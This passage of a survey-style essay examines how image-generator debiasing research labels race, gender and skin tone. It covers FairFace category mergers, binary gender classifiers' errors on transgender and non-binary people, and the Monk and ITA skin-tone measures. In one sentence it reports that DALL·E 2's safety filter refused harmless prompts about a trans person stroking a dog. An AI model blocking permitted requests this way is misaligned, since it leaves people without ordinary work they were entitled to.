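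*FairGen* (2025), which trains small add-on modules for a generator, uses the same four groups. In one example, "a photo of a banker", the classifier counted 10 WMELH bankers, 2 Asian, 1 Black and 1 Indian before debiasing, and 4 WMELH, 4 Asian, 4 Black and 3 Indian afterwards.

Other researchers use different race groups, including some who leave the generator's weights unchanged. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, multiply the numbers that represent a prompt by a matrix chosen so that "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" come out nearly the same. They cite FairFace as the basis for their race categories but use five groups, with a separate Latino group and no Middle Eastern one. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, adjust the prompt's numbers as the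 image forms. They balance only White, Black and Asian, and use a FairFace classifier to label the results.

| Work | Race groups | Equal share | Middle Eastern faces | Latino faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | WMELH, Asian, Black, Indian | 25% | in WMELH | in WMELH |
| *FairGen* | WMELH, Asian, Black, Indian | 25% | in WMELH | in WMELH |
| Chuang and colleagues | White, Asian, Black, Indian, Latino | 20% | no group | own group |
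| Kim, Kim and Baik | White, Black, Asian | 33% | no group | no group |
| Li and colleagues (PopAlign) | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Middle Eastern, Latino | 17% | own group | own group |

All five combine East and Southeast Asian faces. The FairFace results support that choice, since the classifier often confused the two groups. The case for WMELH is less clear. Latino faces were the hardest to recognise, but on the outside test sets the classifier did better on Middle Eastern faces (74%) than on Indian faces (61%), and Shen and colleagues kept Indian as a separate group. Accuracy alone can't justify or rule out a merger, because it doesn't show which groups a classifier confuses with each other, and Shen and colleagues trained their own classifiers. They do not report trying a five-group scheme that kept Middle Eastern faces separate.

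Merging the groups also removes much of what set FairFace apart. Kärkkäinen and Joo believed it was the first large dataset of everyday photographs to include Latino and Middle Eastern faces and to distinguish East Asian from Southeast Asian faces. They called the absence of such groups from datasets "a strong form of discrimination".

### What counts as balanced after a merger

Equal shares mean something different under each scheme. The table compares equal shares for four groups with equal shares for all seven.

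| Faces | Equal shares for four groups | Equal shares for seven groups |
|---|---|---|
| White, Middle Eastern and Latino together | 25% | 43% |
| East and Southeast Asian together | 25% | 29% |
| Black | 25% | 14% |
| Indian | 25% | 14% |

Under the four-group target, Black and Indian people each appear almost twice as often as under the seven-group target, while the three groups merged as WMELH share a quarter of the images. Neither target is more neutral, because each gives equal weight to every group on its list, and dividing or combining groups changes the target. Shen and colleagues could have kept the four-group classifier and asked for 43% WMELH, which is the combined share of those three groups under the seven-group target.

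The four-group target also doesn't specify how the WMELH quarter is divided among the groups it merges. For example, a retrained model could draw 25% White, 25% East Asian, 25% Black and 25% Indian people, and nobody from the other three groups. On the bias measure of Shen and colleagues, this model gets a perfect score of 0 with the four merged groups. With all seven groups, the same images score 0.14, half the maximum of 0.29, which a model would get by drawing only one group.

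Conversely, if a generator drew all seven groups equally often, 43% of its faces would be WMELH. It would therefore score 0.17 on the four-group measure, which is worse than the 0.12 that Shen and colleagues achieved by training on race.

Shen and colleagues' training method gives some reason to expect that the WMELH faces stay mostly White. The classifier gives a single probability for WMELH, so changing a White face to a Middle Eastern one doesn't reduce the alignment loss, but it still incurs the penalty for altering the original image. If the original model drew a White man and his target is WMELH, leaving him unchanged gives the lowest loss. They measure race only in the four merged groups, so their results can't show how many Latino or Middle Eastern people the retrained model draws.

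Keeping the groups separate would not necessarily help. If a classifier recognises a quarter of Latino faces, a generator trained to match its "Latino" category may produce faces that people wouldn't recognise as Latino. Researchers could instead train on the merged groups and have people count the finer ones in the generated images. Chuang and colleagues showed that such a count is feasible by having annotators of different genders, races and nationalities label 500 images from each model, though with the same five groups as in the rest of their experiments.

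### The dispute over fixed categories

A more basic objection is that race does not divide into a fixed list of categories. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) argue that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, when it is a product of history and institutions and could have been defined differently. Their example is a well-known dispute over software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Both sides relied on race labels from a Florida sheriff's office, and the journalists who started the debate did not know how the office had assigned them. Such labels may come from the defendant, state records or an officer's impression, and a person's recorded race can differ from one record to another.

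Hanna and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring race, because without measurement nobody can tell whether a system treats some groups worse. They ask researchers to explain who is classifying people and for what purpose, and to choose a measure of race that suits the problem.

According to Hanna and colleagues, Benthall and Haynes argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) that a system that uses racial categories reinforces them, while one that ignores race reproduces existing inequality. To avoid both, they propose that a program should find "race-like" categories in data on segregation, without using official race labels. Hanna and colleagues disagree with this remedy. They argue that race affects people's lives under its existing names, and that users would read the new categories as race anyway, just as customers of DNA-testing companies take genetic ancestry for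 race. They also doubt that categories derived from where people live would suit other problems, such as employment or criminal justice.

The proposal would be even harder to apply to image generators. A generated doctor has only an appearance, with no address, neighbours or history of exclusion from which a program could work out a category. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, attribute to Hanna and colleagues the point that people are affected by the race others believe them to be. For generated images, this is a reason to count perceived race despite its flaws, since a viewer who sees only White surgeons gets the same impression whether or not the category is theoretically sound.

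Khan and Fu tested the objection experimentally. They reasoned that a classifier learns its training dataset's rules for assigning race, both written and unwritten. They trained classifiers on four datasets, including FairFace, that all use the categories White, Black, East Asian and South Asian, and had every classifier label the same faces. If the datasets applied the categories in the same way, the classifiers should have agreed.

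Khan and Fu found that the datasets share names for racial categories but each has its own version of them, and that some categories are less consistent across datasets than others. The classifiers tended to agree on faces that fit a stereotype. For example, among people whom annotators had labelled White, agreement was most likely if the person was blond. Khan and Fu also collected a small set of faces from particular ethnic groups and found that the classifiers excluded some of these groups from the racial category where they should belong geographically.

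The cross-dataset tests in *FairFace*, which use four broad races to make the datasets comparable, also suggest that annotators disagreed about race. For non-White faces, a classifier trained on UTKFace matched 84% of UTKFace's labels but only 69% of FairFace's, and one trained on LFWA+ matched 87% of LFWA+'s labels but only 38% of UTKFace's. The corresponding figures for White faces were all 80% or higher. Some of the drop between datasets is due to differences in the photographs, such as lighting and pose, so the figures overstate the disagreement.

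Khan and Fu expected such differences for two reasons. The first is that earlier studies had found that people's own racial identity affects how they classify others, and that observers agree less about people who are neither White nor Black. FairFace's description of its labelling doesn't give the race or nationality of the Mechanical Turk workers. The second reason is that a few tens of thousands of photographs can't represent categories that contain billions of people, so each dataset samples a different part of the population.

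They add that perfect agreement would not be reassuring either, because all the datasets could have adopted the same stereotype. This complicates the usual response to a poor classifier, which is to train a more accurate one, because a classifier can become more accurate by learning the annotators' stereotypes better.

A coarse scheme can still be useful. If WMELH was the largest group in Shen and colleagues' images and the other three were equally common, training on race raised each of those three from about 4% of the images to about 19%. An imbalance as large as the original does not depend on exactly where annotators draw the line between White and Middle Eastern, and dividing WMELH into smaller groups would not produce more Black faces. It would also take a great many classification errors to show such an improvement if there had been none.

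When people labelled the images of Chuang and colleagues by hand, the distance from equal shares for race also fell, from 0.72 to 0.59 (the maximum for five groups is 0.89). The drop was modest, but it did not depend on an automatic classifier. The annotators still had to choose from a fixed list, so the result is better evidence against doubts about the classifier than against the objections of Hanna and colleagues. Researchers can use the coarse groups to detect and reduce the shortage of Black, Asian and Indian people. The coarse groups provide no evidence about Latino, Middle Eastern, Native American or Pacific Islander people, although a claim that a model is "racially balanced" usually includes them.

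### People of mixed heritage

FairFace labels each face with exactly one race and has no category for people whose parents are from different groups. Khan and Fu consider this one of the basic defects of such schemes and argue that adding more categories would not fix it. Chuang and colleagues found racial bias harder to reduce than gender bias, and one reason they give is that people may identify with several races.

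When a generator is retrained, the problem goes beyond counting, because the distributional alignment loss gives each image a single target category. Suppose the generator produces an image of a woman, and the classifier assigns a 50% probability to Black and 50% to WMELH. If either category becomes her target and passes the confidence threshold, the cross-entropy is 0.69. It drops to 0.11 if her features change until the classifier assigns the target a probability of 90%. The loss therefore penalizes her mixed appearance and trains the generator to make her look more typical of one group.

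A generator could thus reach equal shares by drawing fewer people who look mixed. The bias measure would not detect the change, because it also assigns each face to a single group. Recording how the annotators' votes split would allow a softer target, such as half Black and half White, but a split vote can mean either that the face looks mixed or that the picture is blurred.

### The categories outside the United States

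The list of groups that Kärkkäinen and Joo took from the Census is subject to revision. Under the federal standard in force at the time, "White" included people with origins in the Middle East and North Africa, and Hispanic or Latino was an ethnicity recorded in a separate question. In March 2024, the US Office of Management and Budget revised the standard. It combined the two questions, made Hispanic or Latino a category alongside the others, and added a category for Middle Eastern or North African people. Respondents may choose more than one category. As issued, the revision gave federal agencies five years to comply.

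FairFace had made similar distinctions in 2019, whereas the WMELH merger combines the groups that the revised standard separates. Whatever happens to the revision in federal statistics will not directly affect existing debiasing methods, because the labels in FairFace stay the same unless somebody relabels the faces.

FairFace's seven groups fit other countries less well. Khan and Fu give the Indian category as an example. If it refers to the modern state, it follows borders drawn for political reasons in a colonial partition. If it refers to South Asia as a whole, it includes people in north-eastern India whose features are more common in East Asia and whom most observers would label East Asian. "Latino" describes nearly everyone in Latin America, so it doesn't distinguish one Venezuelan from another. The FairFace classifier's overall race accuracy was also lower on the tweets from France,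 Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela (73%) than on the news pictures (87%) or the protest pictures (85%), although these sets differ in more than geography.

A uniform target can be wrong for a prompt that names a place. Equal shares for four groups would make three quarters of the people in "a photo of a nurse in Manila" something other than Asian. If the prompt named Nigeria, nearly all realistic pictures would fall into the Black category, and the classifier's results would show a severe imbalance even if the pictures reflected the country's many ethnic groups well. Khan and Fu point out that each racial category contains hundreds of ethnic groups, and that a fairness test using only racial categories can't detect bias against any one of them. A uniform target can also be wrong for historical prompts, which Li and colleagues avoided.

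A retrained generator may not actually draw nurses in Manila this way. Shen and colleagues trained on prompts that name an occupation but no country, and the effect weakened when they tried differently worded prompts. A strong cue such as "Manila" may or may not override what the model learned from "a photo of the face of a nurse". The standard test prompts of Shen and colleagues, *FairGen*, Chuang and colleagues, and Kim, Kim and Baik also leave out the country, so the bias scores from these prompts do not measure how debiasing affects pictures set in a particular country or period.

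## Binary gender classifiers and the people they leave out

Most of the debiasing experiments described so far use two gender categories, male and female, and aim for half of each. Gender classifiers are far more accurate than race classifiers, but researchers usually measure that accuracy on faces already labeled male or female. These measurements provide little evidence of how well the classifiers work for transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth, and none for non-binary people, who are not exclusively men or women.

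### The labels and the visible cues

When Shen and colleagues debiased gender alone, they trained their classifier on CelebA, a dataset that Liu, Luo and colleagues published in 2015. It contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, including "Male" but not "Female", so anyone who trains a gender classifier on CelebA treats every "no" for "Male" as a woman.

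FairFace uses two gender labels, which Mechanical Turk workers assigned by majority vote, as they did for race. Its training photographs are 47% female overall, but the balance varies between racial groups. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020) reports that the training set includes 6,369 Middle Eastern men and only 2,847 Middle Eastern women. Neither dataset records how the people in the photographs describe their own gender.

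A classifier can use anything in the picture that separates the two labels. CelebA also has labels for lipstick, heavy make-up, beards and moustaches, which correlate strongly with "Male". A network can therefore label most images correctly by learning to recognise celebrities' make-up and facial hair.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues tested this in *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms* (2020). They trained one gender classifier on CelebA and another on FairFace, then generated synthetic faces that differed in one feature at a time. Human observers checked what each face looked like. Hair length, facial hair and age all affected the classifiers' errors. A conventional comparison of real photographs had linked the errors to skin colour instead, but skin colour and hair length can vary together in such photographs, which makes their effects hard to separate.

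By contrast, an earlier experiment by Muthukumar and colleagues found that hair length did not predict a classifier's accuracy, according to the summary in *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019). Changing only the skin colour in photographs of politicians also hardly affected the classifier's decisions. The eyes, cheeks and lips were the most informative parts of the face, which suggests that the classifier may have relied on eye and lip make-up, though the shape of the eyes and lips could also explain the result. The two experiments used different faces and networks, so the role of hair probably depends on the classifier.

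### Error rates on real people

The politicians' photographs came from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial gender classifiers. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and by skin type, using the six-type Fitzpatrick scale from medicine. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after the companies had updated their products. The table gives the error rates.

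| Service | Lighter-skinned men, first test | Darker-skinned women, first test | Darker-skinned women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The drop shows that much of the problem was fixable, but other classifiers had not necessarily improved. In the same retest, Amazon's service, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31% of the darker-skinned women.

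The classifiers in debiasing experiments are mostly research models, so the results of Krishnan and colleagues are more relevant. They trained five networks on FairFace and tested them on other FairFace photographs. Most reached about 91% accuracy overall, but all five did worst on Black women, with an average of 75%, which was pulled down by one network that performed poorly on everybody. Two of the others were better at recognising women than men in every race group except Black. FairFace has about as many Black women as Black men, so an imbalance between them can't explain the gap. Krishnan and colleagues suggest differences in facial structure as a possible cause. Errors this uneven can shift the shares of men and women that a generator learns to draw.

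Scheuerman and colleagues tested how gender classifiers label people outside the usual categories. They first examined the documentation of ten commercial services and found that eight classified gender, all with only two values. They then collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had put on their own pictures: #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. They kept only clear, unfiltered photographs of a single face that was at least 75% visible, so poor image quality explains few of the errors.

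Four of the five services they tested on these photographs returned a gender. On average, these four correctly classified about 98.3% of the photographs tagged #woman and 97.6% of those tagged #man, but they classified up to 38% of the trans men as women. The researchers' university, CU Boulder, announced the study in *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019), which gives an error rate of more than a third for transgender people in general. That figure fits the worst result for trans men, not the average for all trans people.

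The error rate was 100% for photographs tagged #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender because the services were designed to return one of two gender labels, neither of which could be correct. More training data would not change this. The services' confidence scores did not indicate the problem either. IBM's service labeled a stock photograph standing in for an #agender post "female" with a score of 0.9999.

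### Keyes's objection to gender recognition

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) argues that such failures result from the idea of gender that researchers build into the technology. Keyes read 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in leading computer-vision venues, and checked each for the assumptions that gender has two categories, that it can't change, and that it is visible in the body.

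| Assumption | All 58 papers | Papers mainly about gender |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 94.8% | 92.9% |
| Unchangeable | 72.4% | 71.4% |
| Physiological | 60.3% | 82.1% |

Most of the remaining papers did not discuss this assumption. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they suspected a face labelled female was "a man in a wig". As Keyes points out, they did not consider that the person might be transgender.

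These percentages describe what the papers did, not necessarily what their authors believe. A paper counts as treating gender as binary if its dataset has only two labels and it doesn't mention that this might leave anyone out. The assumption that gender is physiological fits poorly with the experiments on hair and make-up. If a classifier relies on lipstick and beards, it measures how people present themselves, even if its developers believe it measures anatomy. Keyes found some papers that openly used presentation in place of anatomy, and argues that this has the same flaw because it still treats outward appearance as what gender consists of.

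Keyes then considers what happens when other people adopt the technology. An architect who installs gender recognition at bathroom doors has a reason to leave out gender-neutral bathrooms, because the system can't assign anyone to them. Social scientists who use it to study men and women online end up with data on two genders only. Keyes looked at 12 such studies, and none mentioned transgender people or questioned the software's categories. One compared the software's labels with users' own profiles. The labels matched for 82% of the users who called themselves, for example, a wife or mother, and for 86% of those who called themselves, for example, a "husband" or "dad".

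Some of the harms that Keyes describes, such as the hurt a trans man may feel when a billboard takes him for a woman, can happen only to real people, not to a generated doctor. The argument about adoption applies more directly to image generators. A developer who retrains a generator with a two-category classifier is in much the same position as the architect. The classifier can't count people outside its categories, so the developer can't use it to make the generator depict them more often.

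### Google and Microsoft withdraw their gender labels

In a February 2020 email reported by *Business Insider*, Google told developers that its Cloud Vision service would label people as "person" instead of "man" or "woman". Google said that a person's gender can't be inferred from appearance and that the labels conflicted with its principle of avoiding unfair bias. Google's face analysis had never included a gender classifier, so the change affected only the general image labels.

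Microsoft went further in June 2022, announcing that its Face service would stop predicting gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up. New customers lost access to these predictions immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft explained that people could misuse the predictions to stereotype others, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

Scheuerman and colleagues had recommended a different solution. SciTechDaily reports that they wanted companies to replace gender with specific labels such as "long hair" or "make-up", which are among the features that Microsoft later withdrew as well. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, applied a similar idea to image generators. They consider it fundamentally inappropriate to classify gender from appearance. Instead, they gave generators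 prompts such as "A man sitting at a table" and "A woman sitting at a table" and had people record which of 15 items of clothing and accessories appeared. Their score is the average difference in frequency:

GEP = (1/n) Σⱼ |f_woman,j − f_man,j|

where f_woman,j is the share of images from the "woman" prompts that contain item j, f_man,j is the corresponding share for "man", and n is the number of items. A score of 0 means that the model dresses men and women alike.

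This avoids guessing anyone's gender because the prompt specifies it, but it can't replace a gender classifier in debiasing, where the prompt doesn't specify one. Counting ties and dresses in pictures of doctors doesn't show how many of the doctors are women. A generator trained to draw equal numbers of people with long and short hair could do so by drawing only men.

Amazon kept its gender prediction but added a warning for developers to the documentation, saying that the prediction describes physical appearance, not gender identity, and suits statistics about groups better than decisions about individuals. By that standard, using a classifier to measure the share of women among 100 generated doctors is acceptable. Using one in training is less clearly acceptable, because training relies on the classifier's label for each individual face.

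### What two categories do in training

A two-category classifier returns two probabilities that add up to 1, so it can't return "neither". A probability of 0.5 means only that it rates the two categories as equally likely. Scheuerman and colleagues found that, for an image of a young woman standing next to a statue, one service gave 0.500002 for one category and 0.49997 for the other.

The alignment loss pushes an androgynous face towards whichever category it gets as a target, as it does with faces that look racially mixed. The push on the classifier's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the target category. The push is therefore five times as strong at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.9, and it disappears only at p = 1.

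Shen and colleagues' gender experiment gives a target to every image in a batch of 24 except the four in the middle of the ranking. Once the generator draws about as many women as men, these four are likely to be the most androgynous faces in the batch. Early in training, when nearly all the faces look male, the middle four are men with average scores, and an androgynous face near the top of the ranking gets pushed towards female. Whether an androgynous face is left unchanged therefore depends on the other faces in the batch, and the target distribution includes no share for such faces.

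Adding a third category to the target would not be enough. Suppose a researcher had a reliable classifier for non-binary people and gave them a share of 1%, which is roughly the proportion of American adults who described themselves that way in a 2022 survey by the Pew Research Center. Among the 24 categories drawn for a batch, the chance that at least one is "non-binary" is

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.21

No image can have a higher chance than this of getting a non-binary target, and the threshold is 0.8, so the loss would never push any face towards the new category. With these settings, a category needs a share of at least 6.5% to have any effect, or the batches would have to grow to about 160 images. A lower threshold would also help, but it would let in less certain targets for everyone else.

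The two-category scheme has categories for trans men and trans women, and a picture of a doctor need not reveal whether she is trans. But training with the classifier favors faces typical of the women in its training data. If the classifier associates some trans women's features with men, the loss discourages images of women with those features, whether they are trans or cisgender.

### The difficulty of a non-binary category

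Shen and colleagues acknowledge that using only two gender categories is a limitation. They say they kept to two because non-binary identities are hard to represent visually and there are no suitable public datasets. They also concede that any method that treats gender as a fixed set of categories does little for people who don't fit them.

The second reason is partly a matter of choice. Scheuerman and colleagues found 1,050 usable photographs that people had tagged #nonbinary, #genderqueer or #agender themselves. That is far fewer than FairFace's 86,744 training photographs, but it shows that self-labelled pictures exist. The greater obstacle is that such a collection could be dangerous. Scheuerman and colleagues excluded several commercial services from their test because the companies might have kept the photographs. A dataset built to train a classifier to recognise non-binary people,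 in order to make generated pictures fairer, could also help someone pick them out of a crowd.

The first reason is harder to overcome. Non-binary people may look feminine, masculine, both or neither, and many look no different from the men and women around them. A classifier can only learn what distinguishes the photographs in one category from those in the others. For a non-binary category, that would probably be androgyny, along with whatever hairstyles and accessories were common in the collection. A generator trained on the classifier's labels would produce people whom viewers could recognise as non-binary at a glance, and the classifier would still label non-binary people who look conventionally feminine or masculine as women or men. A generator also doesn't represent non-binary people just because its debiased faces sometimes blend male and female features.

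Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, examined what generators produce when a prompt does name such an identity. They combined ten prompt templates, such as "person at a corporate event", with terms including "transgender", "nonbinary", "queer" and "two-spirit", an identity of some Indigenous North Americans. They ran the prompts through DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and six annotators described 984 of the images.

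Text or symbols appeared in 28% of the images for non-binary terms, and flags in 18% of those for "queer". Annotators saw nudity or implied nudity in 12% of the images for trans terms and 14% of those for "two-spirit", significantly more than for plain terms such as "woman". The generators often gave transgender women masculine features such as a beard or a muscular build, and often drew two people for "two-spirit". DALL·E 2's safety filter refused several prompts about a smiling trans person stroking their dog, possibly because of the word "stroking".

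All three generators date from 2022, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Later evidence is less systematic. In April 2024, Reece Rogers reported in *Wired* that newer image and video generators frequently gave queer people purple hair. He did not measure how often, but his report suggests that generators can still use stereotypes to show identity even when their pictures are more realistic.

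Ungless and colleagues also asked 35 people who were not cisgender to rate seven ways generators could handle prompts like these, on a scale from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 7 (extremely satisfied).

| Option | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Train on more images of non-cisgender people | 5.3 |
| Change nothing | 3.5 |
| Add a warning that the image might offend | 3.0 |
| Ignore the identity term but add a flag, pin or symbol | 2.8 |
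| Ignore all gender terms | 2.5 |
| Ignore only non-cisgender terms | 2.0 |

The seventh option combined ignoring the identity terms with a warning. Even the most popular option worried some respondents, who doubted that anyone could collect representative pictures or keep them safe. A few saw promise in the symbol because it wouldn't require a person's identity to show in their looks, though others called it a cop-out. In four longer interviews, participants asked for a say in development and for images that reflect the range of gender expression around the world.

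The sample was small, mostly white and Western, and familiar with AI, and the interviews included no trans women. The options also covered only prompts that mention gender, not the prompt used in debiasing, "a photo of a doctor", where the developer must decide how many of the doctors should be non-binary and whether a viewer should be able to tell.

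## Skin-tone scales as an alternative to race labels

Race labels require someone to decide where one group ends and the next begins. Some researchers balance skin tone instead, because they can order it from light to dark without naming a race. Race labels also miss differences in skin tone within a group. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) cites studies that link skin tone to wages, education and health within American minority groups. If all the Black doctors a generator drew were light-skinned, its images could still count as balanced under a race classifier while leaving out darker-skinned people.

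### Three measures of skin tone

Dermatologists developed the Fitzpatrick scale in the 1970s to predict how a patient's skin would react to treatment with ultraviolet light. They based it on skin, hair and eye colour and history of sunburn. People of type I burn easily and never tan, while people of type VI never burn and tan heavily. The scale originally had four types, and types V and VI came later to cover people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. It still distinguishes lighter skin more finely than darker skin. Schumann and colleagues cite a study in which the standard definitions fitted only 42% of an ethnically diverse group.

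The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by how it burns and tans in the sun. This can't be observed for a generated person, so an annotator who assigns a type is only judging how light the skin looks. The scale would also make an odd target distribution, because equal shares for all six types would put two thirds of the people in the original four, which were devised for white skin.

The Individual Typology Angle (ITA) replaces the annotator with a calculation. It uses a colour system called CIELAB, which describes a colour with three numbers. L* runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, a* from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. The formula is

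ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

For skin with L* = 65 and b* = 15, the fraction is 1 and the ITA is 45°. Higher angles mean lighter skin. Researchers usually sort the angles into six categories, and the common boundaries put 45° in "light" (41° to 55°). Schumann and colleagues point out that choosing the boundaries brings back some of the subjectivity the formula was supposed to remove.

The ITA also depends heavily on lighting. If a shadow lowers L* from 65 to 55 and b* stays the same, the angle drops to 18°, which is "tan", two categories darker. Researchers who need reliable values therefore control the light. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) used a calibrated sensor that was held against volunteers' hands and cheeks and lit a patch of seven square millimetres with its own lamps, a method that cannot be used on a generated face.

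The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the Monk Skin Tone scale, a set of ten colour swatches, to cover the range of skin tones across the Americas. An annotator picks the swatch that best matches the person, allowing for the light in the picture. Ten swatches are a compromise between the six Fitzpatrick types and older charts with as many as 36 shades, which are hard to tell apart.

A program can't replace the annotator by averaging the skin pixels and choosing the nearest swatch. When Schumann and colleagues tried this, the results were inaccurate even for patches of skin they had selected by hand. The swatches are also unevenly spaced. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an audit of image generators, found that swatches 5 and 6 take up so much of the colour range that nearest-colour matching assigned most of its example faces to swatch 6.

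### Skin hue

In *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023), Thong and colleagues argue that a scale from light to dark misses part of how skin colour varies, because skin of the same lightness can be redder or yellower. They add a second measure, the hue angle:

h* = arctan(b* / a*) × 180/π

A hue angle of 0° is red and 90° is yellow. If two people both have L* = 65 and b* = 15, but one has a* = 20 and the other has a* = 8, their hue angles are 37° and 62°, so the second person's skin is clearly yellower in hue. Both have an ITA of 45° because the formula leaves out a*.

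The individual typology angle (ITA) uses b*, the yellow-blue axis, but the effect is hard to interpret. More yellow lowers the angle when lightness (L*) is above 50, so the skin counts as darker, but raises it when L* is below 50, so the skin counts as lighter. The Monk swatches vary in hue as well as lightness, but an annotator can't choose the two separately.

Thong and colleagues report that measuring skin hue as well as lightness revealed biases in image datasets and computer-vision models that were not visible from lightness alone. A generator could therefore be perfectly balanced between light and dark skin and still produce a narrow range of hues, though the researchers did not test retrained generators.

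### How consistently people apply the Monk scale

Schumann and colleagues, who include Monk, built a dataset called MST-E to find out whether annotators agree when they use his scale. It has 1,515 photographs of 19 people who together cover all ten steps. The photographers varied pose, expression and lighting, and took all the pictures of each person within four hours so that nobody's skin had time to change. Monk assigned each person a tone and chose a "golden image", the photograph that showed it best. The researchers paired it with a "challenging image" of the same person in worse light.

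They first tested ten professional photographers, five in India and five in the United States. They had considered dermatologists, but in a pilot study some of them tried to work out the colour of skin hidden under clothing. The photographers judged the golden images and, about a week later, the challenging ones. Their median answer was within one step of Monk's for 88.9% of the images in India and 83.4% in the United States. The two groups differed significantly on three of 36 images, but chance alone would produce about two such differences.

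The main study used trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. Five annotators from each country rated each image. The researchers measured the annotators' consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people pictured. Within countries, the correlation was 0.90 to 0.96 for the golden images and 0.82 to 0.95 for the challenging ones.

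These values are compatible with frequent small disagreements. If all ten steps are equally common and annotators are typically off by one step, the correlation is still about 0.89, because the differences between the lightest and darkest people are much larger than one step.

The median of the answers from all countries combined was within one step of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people. On average it was 0.78 steps away, in both good and poor light. Poor lighting made annotators in some countries less consistent, but it did not move the combined answer further from Monk's. People can evidently allow for lighting in a way that a simple pixel calculation can't.

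The annotators' country affected their answers, and it also did so when they labelled 86,809 faces in ordinary web photographs. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least ten annotators per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three, the number used for FairFace.

### A classifier for ten tones

The MST-E licence forbids using its photographs to train a classifier, and two larger datasets with Monk labels have similar restrictions. For *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) therefore assembled 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people from existing open collections, including FairFace and CelebA. One annotator gave each person a single tone for all their photographs, with instructions to ignore race and lighting. Two others independently labelled 1,000 of the people, 100 for each step of the Monk scale. Annotators chose the same step only 38.8% of the time,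 but were within one step of each other 88% of the time.

Matias and colleagues then trained a classifier, SkinToneNet, and tested it on people it had not seen.

| Test photographs | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
| Skin Tone in the Wild | 43% | 87% |
| MST-E, all lighting conditions | 40% | 86% |
| MST-E, golden images | 64% | 100% |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 26% | 71% |
| FACET | 27% | 70% |
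| Random guessing | 10% | 28% |

On its own dataset, the classifier agreed with the main annotator about as well as the human annotators agreed with each other. It did worse on Casual Conversations v2 and FACET, two collections labelled by other teams. Lighting probably explains much of the difference between the two MST-E rows, though there are few golden images. Matias and colleagues found that harsh shadows, overexposure and coloured light could still shift the classifier's prediction along the scale.

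Some earlier skin-tone classifiers reported accuracy close to 100%. Matias and colleagues show that accuracy can be inflated when photographs of the same people appear in both the training and test sets. With this overlap, SkinToneNet chose the right tone about 90% of the time, averaged over the ten tones. The same version was right only 36% of the time on new people, because it had largely learned to recognise individuals or their surroundings.

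The classifier also worked better with the whole photograph than with the skin alone. Its accuracy to within one step, with extra weight for rare tones, rose from 76% to 90%. Matias and colleagues attribute this to clues about the lighting, and their heat maps show that the network focused on the face and nearby skin. Facial features could have helped too, because most of the people in steps 7 to 10 came from one collection of African faces. A network could have learned to associate those features, or that collection's cameras, with dark skin.

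Jin and colleagues deliberately used facial structure to classify skin tone. They generated faces for six ancestry groups, including European, African and South Asian, and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Their classifier combines what this network learned with the colours of the skin pixels. On generated faces labelled by people, its precision was 90% if answers within one step counted as correct, compared with 36% for nearest-colour matching. But a developer who chose this classifier to avoid race labels would still be relying on them indirectly, because the network was trained to distinguish ancestry groups.

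### Rewarding a generator for diverse skin tones

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) retrained Stable Diffusion 2 with skin tone as a target. They collected 240 million pictures of people from Pinterest, captioned them with a model, and used the captions that didn't mention race or ethnicity as prompts. At each training step, the generator made 16 images for each of 128 prompts.

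A classifier then assigned each image to one of four tones from dark to light. Zhang and colleagues describe it only as a pre-trained skin-tone classifier and don't report its scale, training data or accuracy, so it is unclear where one tone ends and the next begins, or how lighting affects the results.

The target is equal shares, which means four images in each tone. The reward for a set of 16 is

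r = −√[Σₐ (nₐ/16 − 1/4)²]

where nₐ is the number of images in tone a. It is 0 for a perfectly balanced set and becomes more negative as the set moves away from balance.

| Images in each tone, light to dark | Reward |
|---|---|
| 16, 0, 0, 0 | −0.87 |
| 8, 8, 0, 0 | −0.50 |
| 8, 0, 0, 8 | −0.50 |
| 10, 4, 1, 1 | −0.46 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 |

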